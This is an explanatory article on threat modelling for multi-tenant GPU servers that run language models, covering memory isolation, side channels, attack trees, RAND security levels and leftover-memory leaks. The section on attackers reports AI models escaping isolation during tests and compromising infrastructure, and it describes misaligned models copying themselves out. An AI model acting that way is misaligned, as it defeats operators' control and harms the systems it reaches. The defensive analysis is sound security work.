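# Threat modelling for the machines that run AI models: side channels, GPU memory isolation and kernel hardening

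## How a model runs on a shared machine

Threat modelling means writing down what a computer system has to protect, from whom, across which boundaries and how. The first things to protect on a machine that runs AI models are the model itself, the text users send to it and the answers it produces. Nearly all of this passes through a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images but also suited to the huge matrix multiplications in a neural network.

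GPUs are expensive, and many jobs leave most of one idle. Kubernetes, the software that many data centres use to assign programs to machines, allocates whole GPUs unless the operator sets up sharing. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* explains that this is wasteful for small jobs. So operators run programs from several customers or users, called tenants, on one machine, and often on one GPU. Tenants have no particular reason to trust each other. One might find data that another left in memory, learn something from how long operations take, flip bits in another's data, or break into the privileged software they all depend on. Judging these threats takes some knowledge of what the machine does when someone sends a question to a language model.

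### From the network to the GPU and back

vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, makes a convenient example. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* divides the work among three kinds of process: an API server that handles network traffic, an engine core that schedules requests, and one worker for each GPU.

Before any request arrives, each worker loads the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, into the GPU's own memory, where they stay for as long as the server runs. A large model needs several GPUs. In an example from vLLM, a model with 405 billion parameters has about 810 GB of weights, split across sixteen GPUs at roughly 50 GB each. The worker then does a trial run, measures how much GPU memory is left and reserves space there for the KV cache, a store of intermediate results.

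Gordic's *Inside vLLM* follows a request through vLLM's code as it stood in August 2025. The API server receives the prompt over HTTP and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. It passes these to the engine core, which queues the request. At every step, the engine core picks which requests to advance and assigns each one blocks of the KV cache. The worker then joins the tokens of many users into one long sequence and runs the model on the whole sequence. Masks ensure that each user's tokens draw only on that user's text. Two people who query the same model at the same moment may therefore share a single computation, in which only the serving software's bookkeeping keeps their data separate.

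The worker controls the GPU indirectly, by calling NVIDIA's programming library, which relies on the GPU driver. The driver is privileged software on the host that allocates GPU memory and passes work to the GPU. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main go-between for programs and hardware. The card also has a small processor, whose privileged firmware initialises the GPU and manages its resources.

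Once the model has chosen a token, the result travels the same way in reverse. The serving software turns the number back into text, and the API server sends it to the user, often one token at a time. In the simplest set-up, the user's data lies in these places along the way:

| Stage | Prompt | KV cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Text and token numbers in host memory | Empty blocks in GPU memory | None |
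| Scheduling | Token numbers in host memory | Blocks assigned in GPU memory, with an index in host memory | None |
| Reading the prompt | Copy in GPU memory, original still in host memory | Fills with results for the whole prompt | First token, in GPU memory and then host memory |
| Writing the answer | Host memory | Grows with each token | Each new token, in GPU memory and then host memory |
| After the answer | Host memory, until the software frees it | Blocks back in the free pool, old contents still there | Text in host memory, then on the network |

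Gordic explains that, by default, a later prompt that opens with the same text can reuse the old contents of the blocks in the last row until the engine needs the space.

### Prefill and decode

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model does not have to process the earlier text again.

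Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and writes their keys and values into the cache. The GPU's computing speed usually limits this phase. In decode, the model generates the answer. Each step processes only the newest token of each request but has to read the weights and that request's whole cache from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of this phase.

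Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache for one request as

2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens so far and b the number of bytes per stored number. The 2 stands for keys plus values. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 heads and a length of 128, and at two bytes per number that comes to 320 KiB for every token. A prompt of 128K tokens fills 40 GiB, about half the memory of an 80 GB GPU. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32K tokens each need close to 1 TiB. The traffic is larger still: if the model writes 32K tokens after that 128K prompt, decode reads around 1.5 petabytes of cached data in total.

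At these sizes, the cache often doesn't fit in GPU memory. Li and colleagues list host memory, solid-state drives and the memory of other machines among the places where serving systems now keep it. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and have to transfer the cache between them. The keys and values derive from the user's text, so a threat model should treat all of these places as holding user data.

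### Memory inside the GPU

The word "kernel" has two unrelated meanings in this field. The operating-system kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, which on these machines is almost always Linux, and the main part of the GPU driver runs inside it. A GPU kernel is a function that a program launches on the GPU, and NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes the name as historical. Any tenant with access to a GPU can launch GPU kernels without special privileges.

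A GPU kernel runs as many threads, often millions, spread across the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has registers, which hold the working values of single threads, and a block of fast on-chip memory. Part of that block serves as a first-level (L1) cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. The program manages the rest directly. NVIDIA calls this part "shared memory" because the threads of one group share it, while the OpenCL programming standard uses the clearer term "local memory". All the multiprocessors share one larger second-level (L2) cache, which sits between them and the main memory. Workstation and gaming cards usually use GDDR as main memory, in separate chips on the circuit board. Data-centre cards mostly use HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor.

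*Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports how long reads take from each level of memory on a data-centre card and a gaming card. Each read depended on the one before, so the GPU could not hide the delay by overlapping the reads.

| Level | Who uses it | H100 (HBM), clock cycles | RTX 5080 (GDDR), clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
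| L1 cache | One multiprocessor | 30–40 | 30–40 |
| L2 cache | Whole GPU | about 273 | about 358 |
| Main memory | Whole GPU | about 659 | about 877 |

Programs refer to their data only by virtual addresses, which a unit on the GPU translates into physical locations using page tables. These tables record where each page (a fixed-size stretch of memory, from 4 KB to 2 MB) is stored. Small address-translation buffers keep recent translations so that the GPU doesn't have to go through the tables on every access. As the basic form of isolation between programs on one GPU, the driver sets up separate page tables for each process, so a process normally has no virtual address that leads to another's data. Lin and colleagues note that the page tables are stored in GPU main memory alongside the tenants' data, so the tables' integrity depends on the bits in that memory staying intact.

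The GPU can also read and write host memory through direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying the data. Prompts and answers move between the host and the GPU this way. Without restrictions, a device with DMA could read anything on the host. The IOMMU, a hardware unit on the host, translates the addresses that a device requests and so limits which host memory the device can reach. How strict this limit is depends on how the operator has configured it. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a refinement in which the device keeps translations that the IOMMU has already approved and uses them to access host memory without requesting them again. It also describes how the driver can move pages between host and GPU memory automatically, so data that a program uses on the GPU may at times be in host memory.

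### Ways of sharing a GPU

Tenants usually get their share of a machine as containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but it shares the host's operating-system kernel, and therefore the host's GPU driver, with every other container on the host. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

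Under time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says each process gets an equal share of time but no memory or fault isolation. Google Cloud says time-slicing gives processes separate address spaces and isolates errors. The two accounts are compatible on memory. Each process has its own page tables but no limit on how much memory it takes, so one tenant can use up what another needs. The accounts conflict on faults, and a cautious operator would assume there is no fault isolation.

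NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets GPU kernels from several processes run at the same time, possibly on the same multiprocessor. Each process keeps its own address space, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal fault in one process forces every other MPS process on that GPU to exit. MPS normally serves one user's processes at a time. An optional mode serves several users at once but removes the isolation between them. Google Cloud recommends MPS for cooperating processes that act as a single application.

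Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits the hardware of a supported GPU into as many as seven instances, each with its own multiprocessors and its own path through the memory system: ports on the on-chip switch, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the main memory. NVIDIA designed MIG to isolate tenants' data, faults and performance from one another, so that one tenant's job runs at a steady speed even when another uses memory heavily. Containers assigned to different instances still share one driver.

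Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) let several virtual machines share one physical GPU. A manager in the hypervisor presents part of the GPU to each virtual machine, which loads its own driver. Each vGPU has a fixed amount of GPU memory reserved for as long as it exists, a cap that plain time-slicing lacks. The virtual machines may take turns on the multiprocessors, or each may have its own MIG instance. On two of NVIDIA's Blackwell server cards, several can also take turns within one instance. NVIDIA advertises hardware isolation of memory and faults both for vGPUs that take turns on the whole card and for those with their own MIG instance, but only those with their own instance get dedicated cache and memory bandwidth.

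With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct and sole use of a physical GPU, though another tenant may get the card afterwards. The guest's own driver operates the card, and the IOMMU has to confine the card's DMA to the guest's memory.

Operators can also give each tenant a separate GPU in one server without using virtual machines. The tenants then have separate GPU memory and caches, but they share the host's processor, memory, operating-system kernel and GPU driver, and often the links between the GPUs.

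### Side channels and covert channels

Page tables and partitions control which data a program may read, but not how long its reads take. A side channel is a physical or timing effect that lets an observer learn about a victim without the victim's cooperation.

Suppose two tenants share an H100 and its L2 cache. The first tenant keeps a small table of its own data in the cache and times its reads. While the second tenant is idle, the table stays in the cache and each read takes about 273 cycles. When the second tenant starts a job, the job's data pushes part of the table out of the cache, and each read of the missing part goes to main memory and takes about 659 cycles. If a thousand reads in a row used to take 273,000 cycles and now take 466,000, about half of the table has been pushed out and the second tenant is probably busy. Real timings are noisier than this. A permissions check would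 not flag these reads, because the first tenant touches only its own memory.

Knowing only that a neighbour is busy seldom reveals much, but different jobs leave different traces over time, and prefill and decode load the hardware differently. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a related effect, delays in moving memory pages between host and GPU, to identify which language model a neighbour in another MIG instance was running.

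A covert channel relies on the same kind of effect, but both ends cooperate. An attacker might have slipped a program into a victim's container, where it can read a secret but has no network connection. The program keeps the cache busy to signal a 1 and leaves it idle to signal a 0, while a second program in the neighbouring tenancy times its own reads. Because the sender makes the signal as clear as it can, a covert channel usually carries far more data than a spy could get from an unwitting victim. A fast covert channel is good evidence that two tenants share some hardware or software, but a poor guide to how much of a victim's data would leak.

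## Writing the threat model: assets, attackers and boundaries

Adam Shostack, a security engineer and author of a widely used textbook on threat modelling, boils the exercise down to four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? The last calls for testing. For a shared GPU server, the others take six steps:

1. Draw the machine's parts and the data and commands that pass between them.
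2. Mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands pass between parties with different privileges.
3. Go along each boundary and list what could go wrong there and who could cause it.
4. Rank the threats by likelihood and harm.
5. Choose a response to each: remove the cause, reduce the risk, pass it to someone else by contract or insurance, or accept it.
6. Write down the residual risk, meaning whatever remains after the chosen defences, with the name of the person who accepts it.

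Shostack's questions keep a team from jumping to its favourite defences. But they aren't specific to GPUs, so a team that doesn't know what a memory controller is will leave it out when answering "what can go wrong?"

### Drawing an example server

In this example, a server has eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Tenant A serves a private language model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Two GPUs could hold the weights but would have little room left for the KV cache, so tenant A spreads the model over GPUs 0 to 3, with 35 GB of weights on each. During the day it runs a second copy on GPUs 4 to 7. In the evening it returns those four GPUs to the operator, who rents them out individually overnight. Tenant B rents GPU 7 and runs its own code on it. Both tenants work in containers that share the same Linux kernel and GPU driver. We assume for now that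 the operator is honest.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a data centre into four zones, and the drawing can start from these. Requests arrive in an access zone, GPU servers make up a computing zone, files are stored in a data storage zone, and administrators run everything from a management zone. Tenant A's weights flow from storage through host memory to the GPUs. Prompts come in through the access zone, and answers leave the same way. Tenant B's programs also come in there, but they run directly on GPU 7. Some of the administrators' commands travel over a separate network to the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard. It can restart the server, change its boot settings and update its firmware, whatever the operating system is doing.

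Nine trust boundaries come out of this drawing:

| Boundary | What crosses it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and tenant A's API server | Prompts and answers | Log-in and input checks in the serving software |
| One of tenant A's users and another | Tokens in a joint computation, reused KV cache blocks | Bookkeeping in the serving software |
| Container and host | System calls, files, devices | Linux kernel |
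| Tenant's program and GPU driver | Requests for memory, GPU kernels to launch | Checks in the driver |
| GPU and host memory | Weights, prompts and answers, by DMA | IOMMU |
| GPU and GPU | Partial results of tenant A's model | The operator's partitioning of the links |
| Earlier and later tenant of GPU 7 | Whatever the earlier one left in memory | Clearing of the memory |
| Storage and host | Files of weights | Access rights and encryption |
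| Management network and server | Firmware, boot settings, restarts | Administrators' credentials |

The boundary between GPU 7's earlier and later tenants is easy to miss because a drawing shows the system at one moment, and these tenants use the card at different times. The later one, tenant B, could receive a lot of data left in the card's memory. During the day the card held 35 GB of weights, a quarter of the model. Suppose another 40 GB held KV cache. If the model has the same shape as Llama 3.1 70B, each of the four cards stores 80 KiB per token, so tenant B would also receive keys and values for nearly half a million tokens of users' text.

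Whoever makes the drawing also has to decide whose interests count. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared infrastructure, in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and operators want protection from tenants' code. The same event can matter greatly to one party and hardly at all to another. The example takes tenant A's side, so the assets are tenant A's weights, its users' prompts and answers, the correctness of those answers, and the availability of its service.

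### Listing threats with STRIDE and attack trees

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. An analyst takes each boundary in turn and runs down the list. On the example server it might produce these:

- **Spoofing:** an outsider logs in to the management network as an administrator.
- **Tampering:** someone changes tenant A's weights, so that the model answers wrongly.
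- **Repudiation:** an employee copies the weights and can deny it, because no log exists.
- **Information disclosure:** tenant B reads users' prompts.
- **Denial of service:** tenant B fills the host's memory and tenant A's API server stops.
- **Elevation of privilege:** tenant B breaks out of its container and gains an administrator's rights.

Nine boundaries and six kinds of threat make 54 combinations, most of which an analyst can dismiss in seconds. The method works well for anything that travels along an arrow in the drawing, but a timing leak doesn't travel along one. Tenants A and B send each other nothing, so no arrow joins them. A timing leak belongs under information disclosure, but that heading includes no prompt to check hardware that both tenants use, such as a memory controller or an L2 cache. An analyst who works arrow by arrow could finish the whole checklist without finding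 a single side channel.

A second list fixes most of this. It includes all the hardware and software that two tenants share, whether at the same time or one after the other: caches, memory controllers, address-translation buffers, links between GPUs, host memory and the driver. Power and cooling belong on it too, since Guo and Tomlinson count malicious power and thermal attacks among the multi-tenant threats. The analyst then works out, for each item, whether one tenant's use can change what the other measures, finds or receives. STRIDE also leaves out accidents. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip passes the factory's tests but later makes arithmetic errors, so a wrong answer from tenant A's model may not be the result of an attack.

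Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, start from the attacker's goal instead of the defender's drawing. The goal is the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. Some steps offer alternatives, while others have several requirements that the attacker must all meet. A small tree for the theft of tenant A's weights could look like this:

- Obtain tenant A's weights, by any of these:
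  - copy the files from storage, with stolen credentials or from a forgotten backup
  - collect them from GPU memory: rent a card right after tenant A **and** find its memory uncleared
  - take over the host, through a flaw in the driver **or** a careless container setting, **and** move 140 GB out unnoticed
  - query the model until the answers suffice to train an imitation

An analyst can attach a cost to each branch. Where the attacker has a choice, the cost is that of the cheapest option, and where it must meet several requirements, their costs are added together. Suppose attacking the driver costs tenant B $200,000 and finding an insecure setting costs $2,000. Taking over the host then costs $2,000, and doubling the cost of the driver attack doesn't change that until the operator has fixed the settings. These estimates are less reliable for the strongest attackers. The US research organisation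 RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that state services reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for, so one more attack costs them much less than developing it from scratch.

An attack tree covers only the goal at its root. The one above has no branch for users' prompts, which would need a separate tree. A tree also includes only the attacks its author knows about, so both methods need outside knowledge of what attackers have managed to do.

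### Attackers by what they can do

The attacker's starting point determines which branches are open. An API user can send prompts, read the answers and time them, but can't directly access the driver or raw GPU memory. A flaw in the serving software could give them that access, and timing may reveal something about other users' prompts.

A co-tenant such as tenant B starts with much more access. It can launch any GPU kernel it chooses, send the driver a stream of requests and time its own work to the clock cycle. It rents this access by the hour, so it doesn't need to break in.

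An insider at the hosting company, or the operator itself, has administrator rights over the Linux kernel, the driver and the management network, and so controls what enforces most of the boundaries in the table. Someone with physical access may have no password but can remove a drive or attach equipment to the wiring between chips. A state attacker can combine these kinds of access, and can also exploit unpublished software flaws and influence suppliers.

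Code that an AI agent writes and runs fits none of these descriptions neatly, because often no person reads it before it runs. What it can reach depends on its sandbox and credentials. An agent in tenant B's container is another co-tenant, but an agent in tenant A's container may be able to open the weight files, which makes it an insider. Guo and Tomlinson also count agents as insiders because agents act autonomously. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, likewise treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, although their draft has no defences specific to it yet. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models got past the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's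 research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An operator should therefore plan for agent-written code as it would for hostile code, even when the customer who runs the agent is trustworthy.

### RAND's estimates of what attackers can manage

RAND sorts attackers mainly by their resources, not their starting position. Its scale of "operational capacity" begins at OC1, one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and RAND also puts insiders at this level. OC4 is about 100 people with a year, $10 million and state backing. OC5 is 1,000 people who are years ahead of public knowledge, with several years and as much as $1 billion.

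Against these classes RAND set 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to stealing a model's weights, in nine categories that run from unauthorised code and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-ins. Most of them concern the organisation around the machine. The following bear most directly on the GPU, its driver and the host, with RAND's score for each class of attacker:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
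|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws that the operator has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extending limited access, for example to administrator's rights | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compromised equipment or services from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
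| Defeating physical protection of hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels, including leaked emanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. Each score applies to a single operation against an average technology company with only common defences. If the attack vector is a way of defeating a particular defence, RAND assumed that the company has that defence. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, though the attacker may still need to take further steps to steal them. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk of discovery.

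The scores come from expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, according to its methods chapter (31 according to its conclusion), from national security, the security industry and AI companies. They gave estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so each score is a rounded estimate of the experts' central view rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded opinions that known attacks contradicted. The experts largely agreed about ordinary software attacks, but side channels were among the vectors they disagreed on most.

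These scores need several corrections for a shared GPU. OC1 and OC2 start with no access to the organisation, whereas tenant B already rents space on the server, so the side-channel score of 1 is a poor guide to what tenant B could learn. That row also combines timing with radio emissions from the equipment, though exploiting them takes quite different skills. The scores cover only the theft of weights, not leaks of users' prompts. RAND lists LeftoverLocals, a 2024 flaw that let one program read another's data in GPU memory, under flaws in machine-learning software and hardware. That vector scores 4 for OC3, so anyone who judged the risk of leftover data from the side-channel row would badly underestimate it.

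The scores also apply to a single attempt, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall chance of success. If twenty tenants in a year each had an independent 10 per cent chance, which still earns a score of 1, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Finally, the estimates date from mid-2024. RAND said the vector for machine-learning flaws could change very rapidly, and Guo and Tomlinson now report that AI has made attacks cheaper and faster to develop.

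The size of the asset matters too, and RAND's scores don't show it separately for each channel. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that frontier models are harder to steal covertly because they take up terabytes. Tenant A's model is smaller, at 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. Leaking it at a hypothetical 1,000 bits per second would take about 35 years. At the same rate, a 500-token prompt, with 17 bits per token, would take 8.5 seconds. But an attacker who controls the host can copy the whole model over a network link of 10 gigabits per second in under two minutes. Slow side channels therefore threaten prompts far more than weights, and the main danger to the weights is a takeover of the host or an unguarded copy.

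### From attackers to security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each setting out the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. A defence against a given vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. By this rule, defences against flaws in machine-learning software start at SL2, and those against side channels only at SL4. SL3 includes dedicated devices for weights, which, taken literally, would keep tenant B off the server. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave, as well as confidential computing, which uses hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. SL5 adds noise and deliberate delays against side channels and keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

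A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five further levels that build on those for weights. Twenty experts at a workshop rated each vector as feasible or not, and the researchers converted their answers to a five-point scale. Careless talk and weak internal processes were rated highly feasible for every class of attacker. Most of this has little to do with the GPU, but an insight can be small enough to fit in a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders might infer part of a model's architecture from its outputs and response times. If tenant A's serving code contains an unpublished trick, the code and the timing of its GPU kernels are also assets.

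Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a non-profit task force, published a preliminary draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026, written as additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The draft takes RAND's OC5 as its attacker. The assets it protects include weights, research software, and the models' inputs and outputs, and it covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy. Computers with direct access to the most sensitive weights sit in enclaves where only tested and signed code may run, so tenants cannot run their own programs there. The draft also requires GPUs that can block the host from accessing their memory without relying on the host's software, and Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of this requirement.

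Opinions differ on how far off SL5 is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's official page, says that on the present course AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can build SL5 facilities today from proven technology. The two claims may be compatible, because RAND's concerns purpose-built sites that only run finished models, and securing those is a much narrower job than protecting training and research too. For more ordinary machines, Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that AI data centres still lacked established standards. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop scheduled that month lists a RAND standard for SL3 alongside the SL5 draft.

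SL5 cannot be the target for a server whose GPUs are rented out overnight. Tenant A can reasonably plan against OC3, which covers organised criminals and insiders, and record attacks by determined state services as a risk that it either accepts or avoids by moving its most valuable models elsewhere.

### Ranking the threats

For the example server, likelihood uses RAND's five bands, as a judgement of whether an OC3 attacker who tried for a year would succeed. Harm runs from 1 to 5:

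- 1: the attacker learns when tenant A is busy
- 2: an interrupted service
- 3: the text of a few users
- 4: the text of many users, or a large part of the weights
- 5: the whole model, or control of the host

The score is likelihood times harm, and when two threats tie, the one with the greater harm ranks first. The numbers describe the server before anyone has added defences. They are illustrative, and people who know a real machine should discuss and set their own.

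| Rank | Threat | Boundary or shared part | Likelihood | Harm | Score | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant B takes over the host through a flaw in the GPU driver or Linux kernel | Program and driver; container and host | 4 | 5 | 20 | Patch fast and limit what tenant B can call, or give it a virtual machine |
| 2 | A careless setting lets tenant B out of its container | Container and host | 3 | 5 | 15 | Check settings automatically before each start |
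| 3 | Tenant B reads what tenant A left on GPU 7 | Earlier and later tenant | 3 | 4 | 12 | Clear the memory and test that the clearing works |
| 4 | An outsider gets into the management controller | Management network and server | 2 | 5 | 10 | Isolate the network, update the firmware |
| 5 | One of tenant A's users learns another's prompt through a shared cache | User and user | 3 | 3 | 9 | Separate the caches of different customers |
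| 6 | Tenant B slows or crashes tenant A's service | Driver, host memory and processor | 4 | 2 | 8 | Limit each tenant's share of the host |
| 7 | Tenant B flips bits in GPU 7's page tables and uses them to attack the driver | GPU 7's memory; program and driver | 1 | 5 | 5 | Switch on error correction and watch the error counts |
| 8 | Tenant B works out from delays when tenant A is busy | Host memory, links between GPUs | 3 | 1 | 3 | Accept |

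The 4 for the driver and the Linux kernel follows RAND's score for machine-learning flaws. One could argue for a 5, since tenant B already runs code on the machine and RAND gives OC3 a 5 for turning limited access into more, but the ranking would stay the same. The timing threat comes last because tenant B has GPU 7 to itself at night and so shares no L2 cache with tenant A. That would change if the operator began to divide cards. If tenant A had part of GPU 7, the harm might rise to 3 and the score to 9, given what Nazaraliyev and colleagues learned across MIG instances.

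Multiplying two rough scales is crude, because a score of 5 can mean either a near-certain nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe. A careful team may decide to treat anything with a harm rating of 5 first, whatever its score. The ranking still shows operators where to start. SecurityWeek describes a list of AI data-centre risks by the company Lava Labs that puts the worst first for the same purpose.

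A virtual machine for tenant B would make both of the top threats harder, but somebody would still have to clear the leftover data from GPU 7. Renting tenant B the bare server instead would avoid sharing, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that full access to a machine makes attacks on its boot firmware feasible, and these can survive a reinstalled operating system and a new hard drive.

The last step is to record the remaining risk. For the timing threat, the entry might state that tenant B can tell when tenant A is busy but has no known way to learn more. It might also state that the head of infrastructure accepts this risk for six months, and that the acceptance ends immediately if any of tenant A's work moves to a divided GPU. Without the name and the condition, nobody would have a reason to review the decision when the operator changes how it shares its GPUs.

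### If tenant B runs the machine

Suppose tenant B is dishonest and buys the hosting company. The hardware, software and drawing stay the same, but tenant B now controls the Linux kernel, the driver, the storage, the management network and the building.

| Rank | Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Score | Earlier rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator copies the weights from storage or host memory | 5 | 5 | 25 | New |
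| 2 | The operator installs an altered driver, firmware or serving program | 4 | 5 | 20 | New |
| 3 | The operator reads prompts and answers as they pass through the host | 5 | 4 | 20 | New |
| 4 | One of tenant A's users learns another's prompt through a shared cache | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | The operator attaches equipment to the memory or the links | 1 | 5 | 5 | New |
| 6 | The operator slows or stops tenant A's service | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

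The threats that ranked highest in the earlier table no longer apply. Tenant B installs the driver itself, so it doesn't need to exploit a flaw in it, and it has no reason to search GPU 7 for leftover data when it can copy the complete files. Stopping the service is now trivial but less likely, because an operator that does so loses a paying customer and reveals itself as the attacker. The leak between tenant A's users still scores 9 because it arises inside tenant A's software, whoever owns the server.

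Most of the earlier responses also lose their value, because they depend on the operator to patch the driver, clear the memory and check the settings. Tenant A can choose another host or rely on hardware that keeps its data from the operator. If such hardware blocked the direct reads, attached equipment and timing would move up the list, since the operator would still have the machine in its building and could measure how long each step takes.

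## Clearing GPU memory between tenants

This section again assumes that the operator is honest. When tenant A hands back GPU 7, the card may still hold about 75 GB of tenant A's weights and users' data. Page tables can't protect this data because the driver can legitimately give the same memory to tenant B, so the data has to be overwritten first.

### Why data outlives a program

When a program ends, the driver marks its GPU memory as free and deletes the page-table entries that mapped it, but neither step erases the data. The next program normally writes its own data before it reads anything, so the old contents do no harm, but a program that reads first will get them. Operating systems prevent this in host memory by filling each page with zeros before giving it to a process. GPU makers designed for graphics, where speed mattered most and leaks seldom had serious consequences, and they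 adopted zeroing late and unevenly.

A GPU's main memory holds many gigabytes of data and keeps it until something overwrites it or the power goes off, so a tenant who arrives hours later can still find it. The registers and local memory, a small on-chip block that programs manage themselves, hold only the working data of recent GPU kernels. Another tenant has to be using the GPU at the same time to get much data out of them, but can then read them repeatedly.

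In 2013, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani recovered leftover data from the main memory, on-chip memory and registers of NVIDIA cards. Lee and colleagues used such data to reconstruct web pages in 2014.

### Leftovers in main memory

Also in 2014, *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, by Maurice, Neumann and colleagues, reported tests of main memory on NVIDIA cards. One program wrote recognisable strings to the GPU and ended. A second program searched for them after the researchers had done one of five things. The results depended on whether the card was using an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that memory can detect or repair flipped bits.

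| Between writing and searching | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user | Strings found | Found if the driver had stayed loaded |
| Restart the system without cutting power | Found | Not found |
| Reset the GPU | Found | Not found |
| Destroy the virtual machine and start another | Found | Not found |
| Restart with the power cut | Not found | Not found |

Loading the driver cleared GPU memory only as a side effect of ECC. It overwrote the memory when ECC was on but left the data intact when ECC was off, so Maurice and colleagues attributed the overwriting to the needs of error correction. Amazon's GPU machines had ECC on by default, but customers could turn it off to gain memory. Amazon told the researchers that it was already dealing with the problem before it handed machines to new customers, but did not explain how.

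Drivers now clear memory deliberately. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, traced the driver's clearing requests and found that the driver overwrites pages as it frees them. The GPU's copy engine normally does this, but in confidential mode a separate security processor does it, following signed commands that an untrusted host can't tamper with.

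According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, the company's Linux drivers did not clear main memory sufficiently, so a process could read data left by another on the same GPU. Linux kernel 6.10 contains the fix. AMD doesn't believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs.

### LeftoverLocals

In the summer of 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, discovered that GPUs from several makers did not clear local memory when they switched between processes. Trail of Bits reported this in September to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and the details became public on 16 January 2024. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes the flaw and an attack on a chat with a language model.

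The test for the flaw used two programs. The first repeatedly filled local memory with a known marker value. The second, which could belong to a different user or container, copied the contents of local memory when its own GPU kernel started and searched them for the marker. A conference talk by Sorensen (2024), also titled *LeftoverLocals*, lists eight devices on which the marker appeared, all with GPUs from Apple, AMD or Qualcomm. The marker didn't appear on six others, with GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel, Arm and Imagination, but Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs.

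The largest leak came from an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This card has 84 compute units, AMD's counterpart to streaming multiprocessors, each with 64 KB of local memory, for a total of about 5.5 MB. The second program could copy nearly all of it each time it ran. The victim was running a model with 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers, so the leak added up to about 181 MB per query.

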